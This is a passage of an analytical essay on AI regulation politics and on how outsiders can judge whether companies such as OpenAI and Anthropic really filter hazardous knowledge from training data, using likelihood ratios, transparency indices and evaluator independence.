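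Sacks has better grounds for saying that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These personal ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but a law that gave METR power over Anthropic's competitors would need to address those ties. Public licensing of evaluators would help, but Anthropic's October draft left it out.

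### What the companies stand to gain

In September 2026, the Associated Press asked former insiders and analysts about the companies' motives for warning about AI, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, described two advantages that don't require a new law. He thought the warnings would please investors before the companies sold shares, and would build "a wall or a moat" by making the largest developers look like the safest investment.

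Conrad Stosz, who used to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests AI models, said that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators and were not asking for more oversight from CAISI. This was a fair description of the voluntary plans of that month, but less so of Anthropic's June essay, in which Amodei proposed testing by either a government agency or private bodies under government inspection. In November Amodei suggested that an agency such as CAISI could set the capability thresholds. Stosz now works for Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, so he too has an interest in who does the evaluations.

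Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk might "dissipate and redirect" public pressure for real change. He believes the danger is real, so his suspicion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. In response, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

### Government action against Anthropic

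Anthropic's relations with the government have been poor, which counts against the claim that it is capturing the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon work, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term normally used for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In June, export restrictions forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

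Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted is some evidence that the company will accept losses for a principle, since a company that cared only about influence in Washington would probably have agreed. But the dispute was about what a customer could do with a finished model, and a company can be sincere about weapons and still lobby selfishly about audits. Hostility from one administration also does not rule out a strategy of regulatory capture, because Anthropic was lobbying Congress and the states, where it had more allies, and because such a strategy can fail.

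In June the government suspended Anthropic's models at short notice, which gave the company a selfish reason for one part of its October draft. Business Today reports that the draft would allow only a judge, not a federal agency, to halt a model. Cimino said that the draft would leave export controls and national security powers in place. If so, the government might be able to repeat the June suspension. Bullock thinks a limit on executive power could be sensible even for people who take safety seriously, because an administration could use that power against a company it disliked. Amodei had already asked for protection against political favouritism in his June essay.

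### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the theory of bootleggers and Baptists in 1983 to explain how some regulations win support. In his example of Sunday liquor bans, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for a rule that also suited the bootleggers. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. They agreed on the rule but would have disagreed about enforcing it strictly against illegal sales, so the details of a law can show which group had more influence.

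Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei as both the preacher and the bootlegger. It argues that Anthropic's voluntary acceptance of evaluators becomes an advantage only if the state imposes them on competitors. But extending the requirement to everyone only removes the disadvantage Anthropic has from following it alone. Anthropic gains an advantage only if its competitors find the requirement more expensive to meet than it does, which the newspaper doesn't try to show.

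The details of the laws suggest that the coalition for regulation exists but is fragile. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, joined Anthropic in supporting the Massachusetts bill. When the October draft appeared, Encode's Calvin said that parts of it had made him "viscerally angry". The campaigners and the company agreed that there should be a law but disagreed about enforcement, where Yandle's theory would predict a split.

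Opponents of regulation form a similar coalition. Their Baptists include people who sincerely fear censorship, a surveillance state, or a future in which a few companies control a powerful technology. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks argued in August that a federal regulator would cause long waits for approval and hold the United States back against China, and many people with no money in AI share that fear. Their bootleggers include investors whose startups would have to comply, and Meta, which opposed SB 1047. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, told Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI.

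This coalition is also likely to split over details. Someone who worries about concentrated power might accept strict rules for the largest developers and exemptions for everyone else, while a large developer would not. A startup might welcome a free, government-approved data filter, but an investor who opposes all new duties would have less reason to. The theory is no reason to trust one camp more than the other, and critics who apply it only to Anthropic leave out the other camp's lobbying.

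### Lobbying over training data

In its main 2026 proposals, Anthropic did not ask governments to require companies to filter hazardous training data. None of Amodei's five principles mentions such a requirement. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists the review of training data among the company's voluntary steps. The published summaries of the October draft describe tests, reports, evaluators and whistleblower protection, but no data filter. If Anthropic wanted to burden rivals by making its own filtering mandatory, it passed up several chances to ask for that.

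Companies have lobbied about training data in other ways, usually for fewer restrictions. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect their ability to train on copyrighted work. Google had earlier warned the EU that the EU's dataset rules would be hard to satisfy when using some privacy techniques, and the industry group EAIF opposed a duty to find and remove sensitive personal data. xAI went to court to avoid describing its datasets to the public.

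These requests concern copyright, privacy and disclosure, and they would ease data rules for small developers too. It is unknown whether any company has privately asked for compulsory hazard filtering. Anthropic's October draft became public only because someone leaked it, and a suggestion about one clause of a technical standard would attract far less attention.

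## How to tell safety investment from positioning

Outsiders can rarely see why a company cleans its data, only what it does and publishes. An observation is evidence of a real investment in safety only as far as it is likelier from a firm that wants safety than from a firm that wants the appearance of it. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the firm wants safety ÷ chance of the observation if the firm wants only the appearance

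A ratio above 1 favours safety, and a ratio below 1 favours appearance. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help outsiders distinguish between the two. Observers update their beliefs by multiplying their starting odds by the ratio.

People on both sides of the public argument often consider how likely a company's behavior would be under one motive but not under the other. Sacks points out that a firm seeking regulatory capture would call for regulation, but a firm frightened of its own product would do so too. A company makes the same mistake if it cites its data filtering as a sign of care without considering whether careless developers also filter their data.

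### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column shows how confident an observer who started at 50 per cent would then be that the firm wants safety.

| Observation | Chance if the firm wants safety | Chance if it wants only the appearance | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence claim that it filters its data | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
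| Release of a working filter | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| No release of a filter | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

A firm's claim that it filters its training data for safety is weak evidence that it wants safety, because a firm that cared only about appearances would probably say the same. Releasing the filter is much better evidence, even though most firms that want safety wouldn't do it either. Outsiders can run a released filter on their own documents and publish its mistakes, which a firm that cared only about appearances would rather avoid.

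The observer's starting point also matters. A sceptic who gave the firm a 10 per cent chance of wanting safety would move to 13 per cent after the firm said that it filters its data, and to 40 per cent after it released the filter. The sceptic should not multiply the two ratios together, because nearly every firm that releases a filter also says that it filters, so the claim adds almost no evidence once the filter is public.

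A firm can want both a safer model and a better reputation, so the two hypotheses overlap. The arithmetic works only if they exclude each other, so it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the firm would still clean its data if nobody outside could ever find out. A firm that would do so wants safety, even if it also enjoys the credit. This is still a simplification, because a firm that nobody could check might keep a cheap filter and drop an expensive one.

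### Safety or capability

Before asking about motive, an outsider can check whether a claimed safety improvement actually improves safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for the safety benchmarks researchers used at the time.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weights that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the same order, and they treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

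Two popular tests of alignment followed capability closely. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability and 79.8 per cent with the computing power used in training. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had correlations of 62.1 and 61.5 per cent. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these alignment tests and report progress on alignment.

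A safety property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their results describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and may not hold for current ones. They recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability.

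Hazard filtering should be harder to fake this way. More capable models usually know more about dangerous subjects, so training a larger model would tend to raise its score on tests of hazardous knowledge. But a model can also score low because it is bad at everything, so a developer has to publish general scores too, as the teams behind the 2025 filtering experiments did.

The tests in those experiments have a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on papers from the team behind WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test, and then measured the result with WMDP's questions. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on examples Claude had written by answering WMDP questions, and also used WMDP for the final result. A filter developed with material from one test may look better on that test than on others. An outside evaluator could check this with questions the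 developer has never seen.

### Disclosure of the method

A useful account of a filter would let another team rebuild it. It would define the subject to be removed, describe the classifier and its training examples, and give the threshold, the share of documents removed and the effect on tests of both hazardous and harmless knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues wrote that some model providers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made.

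Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, provides much of this for its test models. But Chen and colleagues give the threshold (0.939) without saying how many documents it removed. Another team can't interpret the threshold without the classifier that produced the scores.

A firm may have good reason to publish less, since a complete list of terms and examples from a real weapons filter could help someone find the material it removes. O'Brien and colleagues say they could be fairly open because their documents were only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Secrecy about a weapons filter's terms and examples is weaker evidence of positioning than secrecy about, say, the percentage of documents removed, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

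The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 items of information they could publish about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Twenty of the items concern data, and three of those cover how a developer processes its data, for what purpose and with which techniques.

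Training data is among the subjects that companies disclose least about. Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), highlights low scores on how companies acquire data and on basic properties of the data, such as its size and whether outsiders can use it. Scores were also low in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which gave Meta 40 per cent of the available points for data, OpenAI and Google 20 per cent each, and Anthropic none.

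Large companies can disclose more, as IBM showed by scoring 95 overall in 2025. Publishing a model's parameters does not guarantee openness about data. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, scored 32 and 26 overall. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they said more about how people may use their models.

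The fall in the average partly reflects harder questions. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also cautions readers to take this change into account. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish, which harder questions can't explain.

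The Index measures what companies disclose, so a firm could earn points by describing how it removes duplicates, even if it did nothing about weapons-related data. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. The average rose by nearly 10 points after companies saw their first scores and replied. Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025, so the Index team assembled one from public documents, which may have lowered Anthropic's score.

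### Use in released models

A company can run an excellent filtering experiment and still sell models trained on unfiltered data. The evidence to look for is a statement from the developer of what it removed from the training data of a specific released model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on data filtering for these open-weight models. It reports that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. This probably removed harmless biology as well, and it makes the filter harder to assess, because any gap in the model's knowledge could come from the filter or the cuts.

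Chen and colleagues describe their filter in much more detail, but do not say whether Anthropic applied it to any version of Claude that it released. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had set out the company's defences against people who want help with weapons. It lists classifiers that screen conversations, later monitoring for misuse, vetting of trusted users, rewards for reporting weaknesses, outside intelligence on attackers and plans for a quick response, but it does not list data filtering.

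This omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic was not filtering Claude's data. The report covers safeguards on the use of a finished model, and the public version leaves out some confidential material, so a company that did filter its data could easily have written the same list.

### Cost, help for rivals and persistence

The best evidence of safety investment would be a commercial sacrifice, such as accepting a filter that makes a product measurably worse at something customers want, because a company interested only in positioning would be less likely to make one. The share of documents removed is poor evidence because a filter can remove many documents with little effect on performance. O'Brien and colleagues removed about a tenth of their data with one keyword filter and saw little change on most benchmarks.

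OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, nearly matches its o3 model on a test of health conversations, so any damage the filter did to the model's medical knowledge was probably small. This is good for users, but it leaves no visible sacrifice from which to infer a motive. A visible sacrifice wouldn't prove a safety motive either, since a firm may lose useful data because its filter is bad or its lawyers are nervous.

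A firm that wants fewer dangerous models in the world should also want its rivals to filter their data. It could publish its method, share a classifier under controlled access, or report which approaches failed. Anthropic reported failed approaches from its 2025 experiment, which could help other developers avoid them. A firm that only wanted to look safer than its rivals would prefer to keep these findings to itself.

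Sharing a data filter can also serve a firm's own interests, because regulators may treat the filter as the standard if other developers adopt it. Sharing is better evidence of concern for safety when the firm also accepts alternatives that work equally well.

Whether a company keeps using a filter is a useful test because publicity fades quickly. An outsider can compare the documents for successive models and see whether a filter stays, shrinks or disappears. OpenAI's reuse of its GPT-4o filters more than a year later is modest evidence that it had kept them, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had not updated them. A later document may also omit a filter because the company now considers it routine.

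AI companies have a poor record on safety commitments in general. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a July review by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, and gave no company a grade above C+. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the criteria, but anyone can compare a changed policy, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause, with its old wording. These findings don't show that any company has stopped filtering its data.

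Companies have also become less willing to help with outside scrutiny. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the developers that the Transparency Index contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

### How an outsider could verify a filter

The most direct check is to have experts look for hazardous text in a random sample of the data that remains after filtering, perhaps after a classifier has picked out the suspicious documents. If 30,000 randomly chosen documents contained nothing hazardous, the evaluator could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 document in 10,000 was hazardous. But the dataset for *Deep Ignorance* had more than 400 million documents, so at that rate up to 40,000 hazardous ones could remain.

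The evaluator would also need to know that the sample came from the data the company used for training. The company could record a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training, and the evaluator could check it against the training logs. Without a record like this, a company could show the evaluator a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on.

To measure how much a filter changed a model, an evaluator needs an unfiltered model that is otherwise the same, as in the filtering experiments. Even clean data doesn't show the size of the change. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered versions of their models for others to test. One of their filters removed only 0.94 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

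A commercial developer could also train an unfiltered twin of its model and let an evaluator test it without releasing it. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An unfiltered twin would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed a little over a tenth of the computing, so its twin would cost less than $1 million. But testing a small pair could understate the filter's effect in a large model, since filtering has so far had more effect in larger models.

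Retraining tests whether a model lacks knowledge or withholds it. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on text about the removed subject and records how much training it takes to match an unfiltered model. If a few hundred steps are enough, the model probably already had the knowledge, but if a gap remains after thousands of steps, the filter probably kept most of it out.

An outsider can try a weaker version of this test without any dangerous text, by fine-tuning an open-weight model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If the model then starts answering questions about weapons, it must have learned the material earlier. A model that still doesn't answer is harder to interpret, because it may just need more training.

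Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, and the company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. This is useful evidence about how dangerous the model is, but we can learn little from it about the filter's effect, because OpenAI compared the model only with the threshold and other companies' models and did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss.

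Most outsiders can't carry out these checks on most models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that in 2025 developers most often released notable models through interfaces that kept the parameters on the developers' own computers, and rarely published the training code. Outsiders can retrain open-weight models but usually can't inspect the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the main definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the parameters, data and training code of its national model, so full disclosure is technically possible.

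### The independence of evaluators

The public has to rely on evaluators the company lets in when it can't check a model itself. Their independence depends on who pays them, who chooses them, what they may see and what they may publish. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company may still need its goodwill to get access again.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI hired SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, to assess the model after fine-tuning. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better on tasks relevant to biological weapons than DeepSeek's R1, which was the strongest open-weight model available for comparison at the time but had not had such fine-tuning. OpenAI then found in its own comparison that two newer Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had reached a similar level. It concluded that releasing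 gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI may well have been right, and outsiders can repeat much of the comparison because all these models are open-weight. But OpenAI itself supplied the later finding that supported its decision to release, whereas the less favorable finding came from the outside assessor. If the models had been closed, the public would have had to trust OpenAI on the later finding, which was the more important one.

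Anthropic says SecureBio also advised it on how someone might misuse its models to build weapons. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so a small number of evaluators depend on a small number of companies for work and access. This doesn't show that SecureBio is biased, since a company that wanted good advice would probably approach the same organisations. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its personal ties to Anthropic's leaders raise a similar question about independence.

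Companies can make their relationships with outside experts easier to judge by publishing the advice they rejected. OpenAI's model card lists outside experts' recommendations on its retraining tests, including three that it did not adopt. The experts wanted all the tests to use a stronger set-up in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best one. OpenAI declined because it expected little extra gain. A firm interested only in appearances would be less likely to publish this, although OpenAI wrote both the summary of the advice and the reply.

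Embedded evaluators could in principle inspect the training data and the filter, if companies gave them the full access they promised. Training data recipes are among a company's most closely guarded secrets, so they may be among the last things evaluators see. Mowshowitz also asks who would decide what a company's risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. For data cleaning, such a report would need to state at least the share of documents removed and the results of a comparison with unfiltered data.

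People who run transparency rankings have ties to AI companies too. One of the lead researchers on the 2025 Index joined Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that the team had already finalized the scores and that a colleague reviewed his work.

### What companies have published about released models

The table applies the tests to filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data. "Not checked" means the comparison leaves out the relevant model cards, so the entry isn't evidence of whether a company filters. The comparison also leaves out the 2026 model cards from OpenAI and Anthropic.

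| Developer | Could others repeat the method? | Did it filter a released model? | What did filtering cost? | Does it help others to filter? | Has it continued? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | No, one sentence on the filter | Yes, by its own account | Unknown, with no unfiltered twin to compare | Unknown | Reused GPT-4o's filters in 2025; later models not checked | In part, by retraining |
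| Anthropic (Claude) | In part, for an experiment | Unknown | No significant loss in the experiment; unknown for Claude | Published results, including a failure | Reviewing data for its next model; details unknown | No, the parameters are private |
| Google (Gemini) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | No, the parameters are private |
| Meta (open-weight models) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | In part, by retraining |
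| DeepSeek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | In part, by retraining |
| EleutherAI (*Deep Ignorance*) | Largely, from a detailed account | Yes, for research models | Little on general tests; unknown for specialist science | Published its method and models | Unknown | Yes, with filtered and unfiltered models |

EleutherAI does best on openness, but it also risked the least by publishing. It sells no competing product, and it worked with stand-in material that it could safely discuss. A research group would probably publish this much whether or not it cared about weapons risks, so EleutherAI's openness is stronger evidence that the method works than that the group was motivated by safety.

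OpenAI says that it filtered the training data of a released model, but it hasn't published a description or measurements of the filter. Anthropic has published both for a filter of its own, without saying whether a released model was trained with it. Under the likelihood-ratio test, OpenAI's statement is somewhat better evidence than the invented claim in the worked example, because outsiders can partly test it. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that its researchers took filtering seriously in 2025, but weak evidence about what the company does with Claude.

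Either company could improve the evidence without revealing a list of dangerous terms. It could publish, for each released model, the subjects it filtered, the share of documents it removed, and the scores of a small filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. An evaluator could confirm these figures under a confidentiality agreement. Refusing to disclose even the share of documents removed would count against a company more than refusing to publish the filter, because safety is a much weaker reason to keep that number secret.
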